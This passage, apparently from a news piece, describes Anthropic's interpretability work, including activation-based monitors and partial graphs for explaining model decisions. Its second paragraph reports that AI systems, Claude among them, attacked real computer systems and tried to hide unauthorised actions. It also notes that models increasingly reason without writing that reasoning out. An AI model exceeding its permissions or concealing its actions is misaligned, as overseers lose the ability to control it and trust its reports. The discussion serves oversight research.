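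Anthropic made this change partly because completely explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. Lindsey also gives more urgent reasons. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Developers may therefore catch fewer problems by reading what a model writes, and will need tools that inspect its activations.

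AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or which part of the context led to its decision. These questions are much narrower than the question of how the whole network works. A partial graph could help answer them if an intervention on the original model confirmed the relevant step.

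Anthropic has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. It already uses monitors based on such tools in production, but Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.
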